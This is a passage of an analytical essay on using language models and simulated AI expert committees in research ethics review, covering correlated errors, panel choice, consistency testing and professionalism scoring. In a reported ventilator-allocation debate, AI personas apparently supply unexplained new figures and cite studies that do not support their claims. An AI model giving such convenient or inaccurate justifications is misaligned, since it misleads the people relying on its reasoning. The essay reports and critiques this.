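Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured how often models fail on the same cases. They collected 174,384 yes-or-no verdicts from 28 models on facts, mathematics, code and common misconceptions. When one model judged the same cases several times, its errors were almost identical, with a median correlation of 1.00, and a majority vote among three such runs barely helped. The correlation was about 0.6 between openly available models from different families.

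In Mirror, one expert is enough to put a concern on the list, so the committee misses a problem only if all six experts miss it. Suppose each expert misses a certain problem 40% of the time. If their errors were independent, all six would miss it about 0.4% of the time (0.4⁶). If their errors had a correlation of 0.6, all six would miss it about 11% of the time, according to Li and Hai's statistical model. If their errors were perfectly correlated, all six would miss it 40% of the time, the same as one expert.

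Another measure converts a panel into an equivalent number of independent votes. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of r:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another or which of two explanations fits a story. On the main dataset, r was 0.391, so the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.2 votes. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. By the same measure, ten human annotators were worth four to six votes, so they weren't fully independent either, but they were much more independent than the models.

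*SynthAVE* (2026), a project on labelling products for online shops, found a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family, so six such judges would count as about 1.6 independent votes. Changing the prompt added little compared with changing the model family, although the full panel of 21 judges outperformed each of its members.

None of this work tested expert roles in ethics review, and Kohli notes that personas could change the correlations. They may well change them when the task is to find problems, because a role can direct a model's attention even if it adds no knowledge. A model told to read as a lawyer will look for legal problems, and one told to read as a doctor will look for medical ones, so the roles work like sections of a checklist. That could explain the point about parentage even if the experts were not independent, and a single model with a good checklist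 might get the same benefit with much less computation.

Six simulated experts can reasonably divide up the work of reading a dossier, but if all six find the gene variant unproblematic, a committee shouldn't count that as six opinions. Zheng and colleagues argue that agents that have talked to each other count as one observation, however many there are. Using models from different developers would help somewhat, as would having people fill the seats where outside knowledge matters most.

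### Who picks the panel

Even if the roles only direct attention, someone has to choose them. Zohny (2025), in *Simulating Ethics*, varied the choice directly with a system called ADEPT, the AI Deliberative Ethics Protocol Toolkit. A hospital group in England expects 58 patients who need ventilators and has 32. Six personas, all played by OpenAI's o3, gave opening statements, replied to one another and voted in secret on four rules:

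1. Give ventilators to the patients most likely to survive, reassess every 48 hours, and withdraw a ventilator if a patient's outlook worsens.
2. Rank patients by prognosis and settle ties for the last ventilator with a lottery weighted towards people from deprived areas and health workers.
3. Allocate once by prognosis and don't withdraw ventilators to give them to others.
4. Follow a version of rule 1 with extra points for essential workers.

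Zohny ran two debates and replaced two of the six personas between them. The numbers show which rule each persona voted for:

| Persona | First debate | Second debate |
|---|---|---|
| Disability-rights advocate | 2 | 2 |
| Intensive-care nurse | 1 | 2 |
| Consequentialist (judges by outcomes) | 1 | 2 |
| Virtue ethicist (judges by character) | 2 | 3 |
| Catholic bioethicist | 2 | – |
| Care ethicist | 2 | – |
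| Legal arbiter | – | 2 |
| Deontologist (judges by duties) | – | 3 |

Rule 2 won by four votes to two both times, with different supporters. According to the abstract, four continuing personas changed position, but the paper's vote tables show three. The abstract's claim that the choice of perspectives can change the outcome also needs qualifying, because the winning rule stayed the same. The effect is clearer on withdrawal, the most contentious part of the scenario. Rules 2 and 3 both forbid taking a ventilator from one patient to give it to another, so the first panel opposed this by four votes to two and the second by six to none.

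The reasons also changed. In the first debate, the consequentialist calculated that rule 1 would save six to nine more people than fixed allocation. In the second, after the legal arbiter had argued that no English legal authority supports withdrawal for reallocation, the consequentialist added estimates of the harm from lawsuits, lost public trust and staff trauma, and its calculation favoured rule 2. Zohny finds this shift "adaptively convenient", since nothing explains where the new figures came from. Another persona, the care ethicist, cited two studies that don't match the claims it attached to them.

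ADEPT ran each debate only once, at a setting that makes the model's answers vary, so some of the changed votes may be due to chance. The personas also didn't vote before the discussion, so the nurse may have changed sides because of the legal arbiter or may have leaned towards rule 2 from the start of the second debate. Running the first panel several times would show how much the votes vary when the panel stays the same. Since o3 played every persona, the repeated win for rule 2 could also reflect a bias in that model towards compromises that sound fair, as Zohny acknowledges.

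If the effect is real, whoever picks the panel has a lot of influence. If the two replacements had been a health economist and a hospital manager who both favoured rule 1, and the other four had voted as they did in the first debate, rule 1 would have won four to two. A reader who saw only the tally would take the result for the considered view of a varied committee.

Mirror's list of roles depends less on its designer's taste because it follows national rules. But those rules don't specify the disciplinary expert's field, and both published findings seem to have come from that expert. A statistician reviewing the herbal trial might have asked about the sample size and never mentioned toxicity. An office that uses such a system should choose the expert's field before it sees the dossier, give the applicant no say in the choice, and keep a record of every panel it runs. Simulated members can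 be replaced in minutes, far more easily than a human committee, so someone could keep changing them after unwelcome decisions until the study passed.

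## Can the consistency and professionalism of AI reviews be measured?

Ding and colleagues write in their abstract that Mirror improves the "quality, consistency, and professionalism" of ethics assessments compared with general-purpose models. They measured quality with recall and precision, and they report a score between 0 and 1 for professionalism, but they give no figure for consistency.

"Consistency" can mean at least three things. A model's verdict is repeatable if it reviews the sleep study twice, with the same dossier and prompt, and objects to the enrolment plan both times. Two reviewers agree with each other if they both read the dossier and object. A reviewer should also treat similar cases alike, so one that objected to enrolling silent pupils in the sleep study should object when another team plans to enrol silent pupils in a diet study. A reviewer can do well on one of these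 and badly on the others, so a claim of consistency means little unless the tester says which one the test measured.

### How much committees disagree

Nearly all the evidence on human reviewers is about agreement between committees. In *Inconsistency and Institutional Review Boards* (1982), Goldman and Katz sent the same three protocols to 32 committees at major American universities, and 22 took part. Every protocol had serious ethical problems, a flawed design and an incomplete consent form. According to the summary in National Academies Press' *Selected Studies of IRB Operations*, the committees' judgements varied and a substantial number approved the flawed designs. They were fairly consistent in objecting to the consent forms, but not in which deficiencies they named. A comparison of only their verdicts on consent would therefore have found good agreement, even though different universities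 would have told researchers to fix different things.

The chair of one of the committees later disputed that scientific design was their responsibility. Many committees still have little written guidance on it. *IRBs Inconsistently Assess Scientific Merit* (Kusterbeck, 2025) describes an analysis of procedures and other materials from 36 institutions. Nearly all mentioned study design, but only 53% covered ways of reducing bias, and 10% mentioned confounders, the outside factors that can distort a result.

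Committees also differ on low-risk studies. *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (Green and colleagues, 2006) reports how 43 sites in the American veterans' health system handled the same study, which qualified for expedited review. Ten sites gave it expedited review, 31 required full committee review, one exempted it and one rejected it as too risky.

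Mansbach, Acholonu and colleagues (2007), in *Variation in Institutional Review Board Responses*, followed an observational study of children in emergency departments through 34 submissions. Thirteen needed no changes, 18 received conditional approval and 3 were still waiting for a decision after the first review. Two committees picked at random would have reached the same outcome only 42% of the time:

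(13 × 12 + 18 × 17 + 3 × 2) / (34 × 33) = 0.42

Yet 91% of the committees considered the study minimal risk, and they disagreed mainly about what to ask of the researchers. Each site filed its own application, so differences in the paperwork may explain some of the disagreement. Kappa can't be used to correct the 42% for chance, because calculating it requires verdicts on several studies.

In the most recent comparison, from Australia, the clinical trials group CT:IQ invited more than 180 committees to review a mock application, and 18 returned their deliberations (*Clinical Research Data Sharing Frameworks*, 2025). The applicants wanted to reuse data from an earlier trial on the quality of life of parents with premature babies, who might be identifiable even without their names. *Same Data, Different Decisions*, an article from the Australian Research Data Commons (ARDC), reports that some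 committees approved the application, some rejected it, and quite a number asked for revisions or more information. Many issues came up in only one or two responses. The 18 committees were volunteers, about a tenth of those invited, so they may not be typical.

One cause was a vague rule in Australian guidelines, which allow some reuse of data without new consent if contacting participants again is "impracticable". Lisa Eckstein, who directs CT:IQ's programme, points out that this could mean impossible, expensive or merely burdensome, and nobody knows how each committee interprets the word. A computer could apply one interpretation consistently, but someone would still have to choose it.

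Some disagreement is also legitimate. Vanessa Warren, one of the report's lead authors, told ARDC that committees should consider local circumstances and culture, as long as they share the same ethical framework and understanding of the law. A plan to recruit through a village's only doctor might deserve more scrutiny than the same plan in a city with hundreds of doctors.

Committees can also come to agree over time. Sara Huston, a geneticist who sits on an American committee, told Kusterbeck that in the 2010s members disagreed about which genetic results researchers should return to participants, with some committees too lenient and others too protective. Committees now handle genetic data fairly consistently, after years of sharing information at conferences and by word of mouth. Today's committees might therefore agree more about the gene variant in the sleep study than those of 2012 would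 have.

There is much less evidence on whether a committee would repeat its own decision. An analyst in Relias Media's *IRBs Strive to Improve Consistency of Study Protocol Decisions* says inconsistency is impossible to eliminate "even within the same IRB". This inconsistency is hard to measure, because members who saw the same dossier twice would probably remember it, and if a tester waited until they had forgotten, some would have left.

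Comparisons of consistency between people and models can easily be unfair. The 42% figure comes from different committees, whereas rerunning a model compares it with itself. Even if a model gave the same verdict in 95 of 100 pairs of runs, that would not show it was more consistent than the emergency-department committees. A fairer comparison would give one dossier to several models, or to one model with prompts from several ethics offices. The Sephora Kids test came close to this, and GPT-4o and Claude also differed from each other, most clearly on bias in selecting subjects.

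### Why a repeatable model can be wrong

Suppose a model gives the correct verdict on a certain dossier with probability p each time it runs. Two independent runs will give the same verdict if both are right or both are wrong:

chance of the same verdict = p² + (1 − p)²

Two runs of a model agree with probability 0.905 whether its probability p of being right is 0.95 or 0.05, so a model that is nearly always wrong about the dossier is as repeatable as one that is nearly always right.

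In the sleep study, a model that mistook the parents' permission for the pupils' assent could approve the enrolment plan on every run and get a perfect score on a repeat-run test. A majority vote among the runs wouldn't correct the mistake, because a model tends to repeat its errors, as Li and Hai found.

A low score is more informative. If a model objects to the plan in six runs out of ten, at least four of its verdicts are wrong, whichever answer is correct. An office could run a model several times and send every unstable verdict to a person. This would miss errors the model repeats in every run, so the office would also need to check a sample of the verdicts that never changed.

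Repeatability also matters for fairness, because an unstable model can give different results to two teams with identical plans. If applicants can run the tool themselves, they can also rerun it until it clears their plan. Applicants can exploit a consistent error too, by learning which wording passes and using it in every dossier.

### Ten runs on one protocol

In the most direct test of repeatability on study documents, Fukataki and colleagues ran GPT-4 and GPT-4o ten times each on a Japanese cancer protocol. The 2024 version of their paper rates reproducibility as well as accuracy, and both models' reproducibility was rated "high" in every category.

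The "high" reproducibility rating is weaker evidence of consistency than it seems, because it required only that at least eight of the ten outputs match the protocol fully or partially, whether or not they matched one another. Ten summaries of a trial's design could all match the protocol while mentioning different things, and some did include details, such as the interim analysis, that others left out. A model that made the same small mistake every time would also be rated "high", because partial matches count.

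A better measure is the number of benefits for participants that GPT-4o listed when given the same protocol each time. The customized version, which had detailed instructions, listed the same two in all ten runs. With a plain request, GPT-4o listed between three and eight, with an average of 5.3 and a standard deviation of 1.8. A committee that relied on a single run of the plain request could therefore have received a list more than twice as long as another run would have produced.

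The instructions made the output stable by naming the sections to read, which left the model little to decide. An office can do the same for extraction, but it can't name the relevant section for a problem it doesn't yet know about. The researchers could also check the stable answer against the protocol's two benefits. Without such a check, finding two benefits in every run could just as well mean that the instructions made the model overlook a third.

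### What a temperature of 0.1 does

Ding and colleagues ran their models at a temperature of 0.1 and call this "deterministic decoding". Temperature is a setting that controls how often a model picks a less likely next token. At a temperature T, the software raises each token's original probability p to the power 1/T and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

new probability = p^(1/T) / (sum of p^(1/T) over all tokens)

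At T = 0.1 the power is 10, which favours the likelier token very strongly unless the two are close. If a model gives "compliant" a probability of 0.90 and "violation" 0.10, it will almost never write "violation". But if the probabilities are 0.52 and 0.48, the less likely verdict keeps a substantial share:

0.48¹⁰ / (0.52¹⁰ + 0.48¹⁰) = 0.31

So on a rule where the model is almost undecided, it will give the less likely verdict in about three runs out of ten, and two runs will match 57% of the time. If a dossier involves three such rules, two runs will match on all three only about 19% of the time. An applicant would most want to know that a second run would give the same result on borderline questions like these.

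The software always chooses the most likely token only when the temperature is 0. Even then, outputs can vary slightly because rounding errors depend on how a server groups its calculations. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) used a temperature of 0.2 for part of their experiment in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* and correctly describe it as sampling.

Mirror's committee mode can vary more between runs. A one-word change in an expert's first assessment can change the concern raised, the exchange with the simulated investigator and the final report. The software also assigns each expert's gender at random, so two runs on the same dossier can have different panels. Gender shouldn't affect judgments such as whether an herbal trial needs toxicity data, and repeat runs would show whether it does.

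Mirror may still be stable. Most of its verdicts may be far from borderline, and its rule-based mode gives the model a narrow question each time, much as the customized ChatGPT did. Running the 100 dossiers five times and counting the rules whose verdict changed would show how stable it is, at little cost. This test doesn't require the answer key, so an office could run it on its own files.

### Irrelevant details

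Repeat runs use identical text, but real dossiers always differ from one another. Treating like cases alike requires the verdict to stay the same when an unimportant detail changes.

Shaw and colleagues tested this by adding short emotional passages to moral questions. They took first-person stories from a psychological database, rewrote them in the second person and sorted them into pleasant, neutral and unpleasant. A pleasant story might describe a picnic, a neutral one getting ready for work, and an unpleasant one a foul smell. They left out extreme events, like a death in the family, because those could plausibly excuse someone from a duty. They also tested images, which had similar but weaker effects.

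In one test, the model chose between two actions, such as helping or ignoring the victim of a hit-and-run. Shaw and colleagues recorded the probability of each choice with and without a story before the question. When the right choice was clear, unpleasant stories lowered its probability by an average of 30 percentage points in Llama 3.2 3B, the most affected model. In another test, where a model judged other people's everyday behaviour, the probability that Gemma 3 4B would call the behaviour wrong rose by 48 percentage points after unpleasant stories.

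The 30-point effect on Llama is the difference between unpleasant stories and no story. Compared with neutral stories, unpleasant ones lowered the probability of the right choice by at most 9 points in any model. Most of the effect on Llama therefore came from adding any irrelevant text, even a description of getting ready for work. In Gemma, by contrast, unpleasant stories raised disapproval by 53 points compared with neutral ones. The Llama result may be more worrying for ethics review, because few protocols describe foul smells but all contain pages of text irrelevant to a given ethical question.

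A shift in probability also may not change the verdict. If the probability of the right choice falls from 0.95 to 0.65, that choice is still the more likely one, and at a temperature of 0.1 the model would choose wrongly only about once in 500 runs. An equal fall from 0.60 to 0.30 would reverse the verdict almost every time. The risk therefore depends on how close the case was to begin with. On dilemmas with no clearly right choice, the average shift was between 10 and 21 points, in one direction or the other, which is enough to change a close decision.

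Three of the four main models were small, with 3 or 4 billion parameters, and the effects on the fourth, GPT-4.1, were smaller. Shaw and colleagues say it isn't clear how far the results extend to more powerful models. Simple remedies didn't work reliably, though. Telling the models to ignore morally irrelevant context increased the effect in some of them. Reasoning mode didn't help Qwen3-4B much in a smaller test, and its written steps suggest why. In one case, they included the possibility that a messy roommate had put the user in a bad mood, and the model predicted what a person in that mood would do instead of judging what the person ought to do.

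Shaw and colleagues suggest separating fact-gathering from the decision and cutting the prompt to the core facts. Mirror's rule-based mode already does something like this, because the model sees only one rule and five passages, which would rarely include an emotional cover letter. This is an advantage over a prompt that contains the whole dossier, but the same filter can remove a sentence that matters. The committee mode lacks this protection because it works from the whole proposal.

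Emotional content in a dossier can be relevant. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes an experiment that adds vivid descriptions of the suffering that breaking a rule would relieve. An applicant who wants to test a drug on very sick children could describe the disease in the same way. The suffering should count because it is a reason to do the research. But the disease is just as severe when described plainly, so a reviewer who relaxed the consent rules only for the vivid version would be responding to how the application was written.

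### Two changes to one dossier

A test of whether a model treats like cases alike should include both an irrelevant change and a relevant one, because a model that never changes its verdict would pass a test with only irrelevant changes. In the sleep dossier, the irrelevant change could be a sentence in the cover letter mentioning the lead researcher's exhausting house move. The relevant change would be to the enrolment plan, limiting the study to pupils who sign an assent form.

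This gives four versions of the dossier. A tester runs each one ten times and counts how often the model reports a violation of the assent rule. Here are invented results for three models:

| Version | Model P | Model Q | Model R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence counts as agreement | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Silence counts as agreement, house move added | 10 | 9 | 3 |
| Pupils sign an assent form | 10 | 1 | 2 |
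| Pupils sign an assent form, house move added | 10 | 1 | 0 |

Model P gives the same verdict on every run and is unaffected by the house move, but it reports a violation even after the team has fixed the problem. Model Q makes occasional mistakes, so two of its runs on the same version match only 80% of the time. It is still the only one of the three that an office should consider, because its verdict depends on the assent form and not on the house move. An office that tested only repeatability would choose model P instead.

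Model R seems more lenient towards a tired researcher, but the drop from eight reports to three could be due to chance. If the house move had no effect, about 7% of such tests would still show a difference at least that large in either direction. Each version therefore needs repeated runs, and the tester should try many irrelevant details in many dossiers before concluding that a model is easily distracted.

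Deciding what is irrelevant can be difficult because, as Shaw and colleagues concede, moral irrelevance is subjective and depends on context. The analyst quoted by Relias Media notes that adding a postcode to a short list of personal details in an anonymous survey can make many people identifiable, depending on how diverse the area is. A tester might mistake the postcode for a clerical detail and mark a model down for reacting to it. Several experts should therefore agree on each change to the dossier, and on the verdict it should produce, before any model is tested.

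The irrelevant changes should also include those most likely to cause unfairness, such as naming a more or less famous university, changing the researcher's name or adding a few errors in English. A committee may have a reason to consider a team's experience, but not whether the team's leader writes like a native speaker.

### What Mirror's professionalism score measures

Ding and colleagues define professionalism as the clarity, completeness and "expert-likeness" of a report, including structured reasoning, suitable references to regulations and a professional tone. These qualities matter to applicants. Kudaibergenova and Jain (2026), in *Decision Letters from a Kyrgyz Research Ethics Committee (2018–2022)*, examined 138 letters from a human committee and found that the letters tended to give orders instead of advice and did not explicitly cite national or international guidance. In a presentation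 of the Australian results, CT:IQ recommends guidance for committees on the tone and specificity of their replies and on how to link them to the official criteria.

But Kudaibergenova and Jain also found that the letters often failed to flag critical ethical deficiencies, and better wording wouldn't have fixed that. It's therefore important to know how much Mirror's score depends on what a report found and how much on how it reads. The scores for the rule-based mode were:

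| Model | Alone | In the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.150 | 0.250 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.408 | 0.400 |
| EthicsLLM (full system) | – | 0.792 |

The pipeline more than tripled GPT-4.1's F1, but the model's professionalism score fell slightly. DeepSeek-V3's F1 more than doubled, and its professionalism score did not change. If "completeness" meant finding the real problems, both professionalism scores should have risen a lot. The references to regulations should also have improved, because the pipeline gives the model a specific rule for every verdict.

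The experts' scores seem to depend mostly on which model wrote the text. Ding and colleagues suggest something similar when they attribute unaided GPT-4.1's score to "more fluent but weakly grounded explanations". An office that chose by this score would prefer GPT-4.1 alone to DeepSeek-V3 in the pipeline, even though the latter found three times as many violations.

The full system's 0.792 is harder to explain. Layout can't explain it, because the other models in the pipeline had the same structured prompts. The length of the appendix can't explain it either, if all the reports had one. Training may have led EthicsLLM to write more like an ethics committee. Its reports may also have been better in substance, and the experts may have given credit for that only above some level of accuracy. Or the experts may have known which reports came from the new system.

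The paper doesn't give enough detail to choose between these explanations. Ding and colleagues say that experts did the evaluation, but not how many there were, what scale they used, whether they knew which system had written each report, or how closely they agreed. They also don't say whether the same experts judged both accuracy and professionalism. If so, an expert's good impression of a report on one measure could have influenced their rating on the other.

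The scores suggest that the sample was small. To the four decimals given in the paper, every score is a multiple of 1/120, for example 49/120 for GPT-4.1 alone, 48/120 for GPT-4.1 in the pipeline and 95/120 for the full system. Three experts who each marked ten reports from 0 to 4 would produce scores of this kind, since 3 × 10 × 4 = 120. One expert who marked all 100 reports on a five- or ten-point scale could not have produced 0.4083, and several hundred ratings would be unlikely to produce seven scores that are all multiples of 1/120. If this guess is right, GPT-4.1 lost only a single point in the pipeline. The full system's 47-point lead over GPT-4.1 in the pipeline would still be too large to attribute to chance, but it could easily reflect the preferences of three people.

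### When style passes for quality

In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion and colleagues (2025) had Americans read and rate advice from GPT-4o and from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by a well-known philosopher. On average, they rated GPT-4o's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. Zhu and Lazar cite this among the more optimistic findings on models' moral reasoning.

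The study is good evidence about perception, as its title says. Readers of an advice column usually have no answer key, so "correct" means the advice seemed correct to them. That may be enough for a question about a difficult wedding guest, but a reader who doesn't know the definition of assent could find a report on the sleep study thoughtful and trustworthy even though it approves the enrolment plan. Ethicists should be harder to mislead than the general public, but they can only notice an omission if they know the dossier well.

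Replacing the raters with a model judge brings other biases. Koo and colleagues (2024), cited by Shaw and colleagues, found that model judges tend to prefer longer answers, can favour an answer because of its position, and take irrelevant details into account. A report with eight generic comments might therefore be rated above one that makes only the point about assent. Li and colleagues found that judges can also favour models trained on the judges' own answers, so Doubao would be a poor choice for marking the professionalism of EthicsLLM's reports.

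Even a yes-or-no judge with a fixed rubric is sensitive to wording. Zhu and Lazar collected 5,181 pairs of criteria, one written by a human expert and one by a model, that made the same or nearly the same point. They had a judge apply both criteria in each pair to the same response. When both criteria made the same moral point, the judge found that responses met the human-written one less often than the model-written one. Rewording a criterion can therefore change a response's score even if the moral point stays the same, and a tester who wrote the criteria in one system's vocabulary could unintentionally favour that system.

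### A test with decoy reports

A better test would begin with dossiers whose problems several experts had already agreed on. Each system would write a report on every dossier. A human committee would do the same, because a score of 0.79 means little without knowing what a good decision letter would score. Someone outside the project would then remove names and put all the reports into the same layout.

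One group of raters would mark only correctness. They would receive each report as a plain list of claims, such as "the plan for assent breaks the rule" or "the consent form omits future use of samples", and check the list against the dossier and the agreed problems. The list format removes most of the style before they judge the substance. A second group would see the full reports and mark only the presentation, such as whether an applicant could tell what to change and why. The researchers would publish both marks without averaging them, because a clear explanation can't make up for a missed violation.

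At least three raters should assess each report, and the researchers should publish Krippendorff's alpha separately for each mark. If the raters agreed well on correctness but poorly on professional tone, readers would know to ignore small differences in tone. The raters should also guess which system wrote each report. If they could identify EthicsLLM's reports far more often than chance, removing the systems' names would not have blinded them.

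The most useful addition would be decoys, reports whose writing quality doesn't match their correctness. For the sleep study, one decoy could quote the rule on assent accurately, cite the parents' signed form and wrongly conclude, in polished language, that the enrolment plan complies. Another could reach the right conclusion in clumsy language, such as "Kids who say nothing have not agreed. Rule needs a yes. Change the form." If the researchers also included a polished correct report and a clumsy wrong one, they could separate the effect of style from the effect of substance.

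Suppose that raters gave these average scores for professionalism:

| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Polished | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Clumsy | 0.35 | 0.30 |

Polish would then be worth 0.45 and correctness only 0.05. That would be acceptable in a mark meant to measure presentation alone, but a serious fault in any mark for correctness or in a score meant to include completeness, as Mirror's is. The same four reports could also be used to test model judges, which could mark them thousands of times in different orders and at different lengths.

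The decoys have to be believable, so an ethicist should write them with the kinds of error that models make, such as confusing permission with assent. Raters should know in advance that some reports contain deliberate errors, but not which ones. This may make them more careful than a busy reviewer, so if they still rated polished but wrong reports highly for correctness, the problem would probably be worse in an ordinary office.

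## What is known about committees that use AI?

No ethics committee seems to have published results from using a language model on live applications. In November 2025, Joel Seah, a bioethics researcher at the National University of Singapore, said in *Ethical Controversy Over Researchers — and Soon, IRBs — Using AI Tools* (Kusterbeck, 2025) that committees were not yet using generative AI to support their reviews. If an ethics office adopted Mirror, people would still read Mirror's reports and make the decisions. The tests so far mostly scored a model's output by itself, so they can't show whether those decisions would improve.

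### The Chat-IRB proposal

Seah co-wrote a detailed plan for such a tool, the Chat-IRB proposal by Porsdam Mann and colleagues. An institution would gather its past applications, consent forms, decision letters, minutes and policies, and choose an existing model to build on. Developers would train the model on general regulations and research ethics literature, then on the institution's records. A search system would supply current rules and earlier decisions while the model worked. Before launch, testers would compare its advice with past decisions on similar studies. After launch, developers would keep comparing its advice with the committee's final decisions and train it on the differences.

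The tool would have four jobs. First, it would screen the sleep study's dossier before anyone read it, flag that the consent form doesn't mention future use of the samples, and suggest a type of review. Researchers could run the same screen on their drafts. Second, it would draft a preliminary review with a summary, relevant earlier decisions and a tentative view of the risks and benefits. Third, it would check consistency, both between decisions and within the dossier. If the committee planned to accept silence as assent but had required signed forms for a similar diet study last year, the tool would flag the difference and prompt the committee for a reason. It might also catch the mismatch in the number of saliva samples. Fourth, members could query the tool during a meeting, for instance about published advice on telling teenagers about genes for adult diseases.

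Porsdam Mann and colleagues expect this model to be more accurate than a general-purpose one, and to pick up some of the empathy and judgement in past decisions. They report no test of it and call for pilot studies. The EthicsLLM results showed that a model with extra training doesn't reliably outperform a stronger general-purpose one. This model would also learn from committees' explanations of their decisions and records of their reviews, which Porsdam Mann and colleagues say are often inadequate. A model trained on a letter that says only "revise the assent procedure" would learn to ask for a revision, but not the reason for it.

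Developers who improve the model by studying where the committee disagreed with it can miss errors, because members read the model's advice before making their final decision. If members follow a wrong recommendation, there is no disagreement to study. The model also appears better as members defer to it more. Members could avoid this by writing down their own view before they open the model's report, at least for a sample of dossiers.

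### Deference and expertise

Porsdam Mann and colleagues themselves warn that members may defer to a model whose reasoning looks expert, and gradually stop thinking problems through. They suggest training members to question the output, adding a reminder to each report that the output can't replace human judgement, and setting clear rules for when human judgement takes precedence. Nobody seems to have tested these remedies in ethics review. The reminder seems the weakest of the three, because people soon stop reading a sentence that appears on every report.

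Seah told Kusterbeck that committees may be more exposed to this danger than doctors. Doctors are trained to evaluate an AI tool's medical advice, but many committees have no research ethicist or moral philosopher. In an interview about the proposal by Porsdam Mann and colleagues, Seah also asked whether such a committee might be justified in deferring somewhat to a model that had proved accurate and reliable.

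Hosseini, Eisenman and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view in *Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review*. They argue that humans must always make the final decision, because ethical oversight involves value judgements that nobody should outsource to AI. The disagreement is over whether accuracy could ever be enough. This matters a great deal for the gene variant but hardly at all for a missing statement in a consent form, which anyone can verify. Even so, requiring humans to decide doesn't guarantee that they think much about the decision, since a committee could formally comply by signing forty recommendations in an hour.

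### Mistakes in the training records

A model that learns from past decisions can also learn a committee's prejudices and blind spots. For example, if earlier reviews rarely dealt with a certain population, the model may overlook that population's interests. Porsdam Mann and colleagues propose auditing the training data and the output. Seah argues in the interview that bias is easier to correct in a model than in a person, because developers can monitor a model's output and retrain it. Seah adds that committees should label biased decisions they keep on file and should be free to depart from old decisions, as judges are.

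But auditors can label only the decisions they recognise as wrong. If a committee has accepted silence as assent for ten years and its auditors see nothing odd in that, the consistency check would flag the first member's objection as a departure from past decisions. Seah also suggests a national database of anonymised decisions, mainly to judge whether a committee is too cautious, but it could show equally well whether a committee is too lax.

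### Where the dossiers go

An application can contain details that researchers will never publish, such as the name of a participating tribal community. Hosseini and colleagues warn that a commercial AI service might store such details, train future models on them or let unauthorised people see them. To address such risks, Porsdam Mann and colleagues propose running a small open model on the institution's own servers.

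Running the system locally protects the dossiers better, but Hosseini and colleagues point out that it requires technical staff, computing power and maintenance, which could cancel the savings. Some American ethics offices consist of one person, according to Seah. The offices that most need help may therefore be the least able to run a local system. Several small institutions could share one, but their dossiers would then leave the institution.

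### Responsibility and speed

Brian Earp, another co-author of the Chat-IRB proposal, asked in Kusterbeck's article who is responsible if the AI misses something important. The proposal leaves final decisions to people, but that doesn't settle who checks what. Thomas Harter, who chairs the committee at the American health system Emplify Health-Gundersen, said that the lead researcher already assumes the committee will catch any errors, while the committee assumes the researcher has made sure the science is sound. If a screening tool were added, both could also rely on it to catch problems.

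Seah leaves the question of legal liability to lawyers and lawmakers, and suggests they might start from existing work on doctors who use AI. Seah also asks how often anyone has traced harm to a committee's decision.

Seah expects commercial review boards to adopt AI first because they can build and deploy it quickly. Undark (2024) reports that about half of the boards that reviewed medical studies in the US in 2021 were for-profit. A company waiting to start a trial has reason to prefer a fast board, so a board might be tempted to choose a tool that raises few objections. This concern is inferred from incentives and is not evidence that any board has done so.

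In *New Paper Makes the Case for AI-Specific Guidance in Research Oversight*, Advarra, a commercial board, says that thoughtful use of AI could make research workflows more efficient and consistent. Some of Hosseini's co-authors work at Advarra, so the demand that humans make the final decision comes partly from inside the industry. That demand doesn't fully address the worry about speed, because a person can also approve a study quickly. A board could better address the worry by letting outsiders test its tool and publish how many problems its reviewers missed.

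### What institutions are doing

The *Plan to enable safe, AI-powered innovation in health and social care research*, from Britain's Health Research Authority, covers 2026 to 2028. It concerns research that uses AI and contains no commitment to use AI in ethics review. The authority will clarify when work on an AI system counts as research and what it expects of researchers who use AI to write protocols or translate participant materials. It will also help committee members learn to review AI studies.

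In *AI and the HRA*, from September 2024, Health Research Authority chief executive Matt Westmore described a small project that tried AI on past applications with the applicants' approval. He promised results in the coming months and hoped for a larger pilot in 2025. Neither the results nor the pilot seems to have appeared in public.

Drug regulators have moved faster than ethics committees. Healthcare Management's *UK clinical trial approval times twice as fast with AI and reforms* describes tools that the British medicines regulator uses to scan thousands of pages, flag possible issues for human assessors and help them spot problems that were common in past applications. As the headline suggests, other reforms happened at the same time, so the faster approvals don't show how much AI contributed. They also don't show whether assessors now miss more or fewer problems. In the United States,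 Harvard Catalyst's *Federal Guidance*, a list of policy documents, has an entry on the Food and Drug Administration introducing AI into its own reviews. Hosseini and colleagues report that ethics committees have minimal guidance from government agencies, professional organisations or research institutions.

Other projects help the applicant. The University of Virginia's *Large Language Models for IRB Protocol Generation* asks researchers to donate approved protocols, which the team will use to train a chatbot that helps others draft protocols, consent forms and recruitment texts. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, will host it. Because the donated protocols are all approved, the chatbot may learn what a successful application looks like without being trained on the flawed drafts that committees sent back. It could save everyone time on incomplete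 paperwork, but it could also make a weak study look sound.

Harter's committee has already received protocols that its members believe were partly written by AI, and its application form now asks about AI use. Many of the available drafting tools look poor. Hosseini and colleagues cite a preliminary review of 42 of them. Only four had any training specific to ethics applications, and only five could describe a committee's role, the research it reviews and the standard consent requirements.

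In Japan, Fukataki and colleagues involved no committee in their test on the cancer protocol. They describe the test as the first phase of a project to build a tool for ethics review, and they explicitly rule out using the tool to draft documents.

### Why a good model may not make a better team

Medicine has better evidence on professionals who use AI advice. The NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre reports on a trial of a generative AI tool that supports clinicians, which included more than 9,600 patients at 16 primary care clinics in Kenya. The tool was safe and improved clinicians' decisions, but it did not significantly change patients' short-term outcomes. This may be because many primary care patients recover whatever the clinician decides.

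The clinicians in the trial made better decisions with AI advice, which is encouraging. But the trial also shows that improving one stage may not improve the next. An ethics committee could use a tool to write more thorough letters without protecting participants any better, for instance if all the extra comments were about the wording of information sheets.

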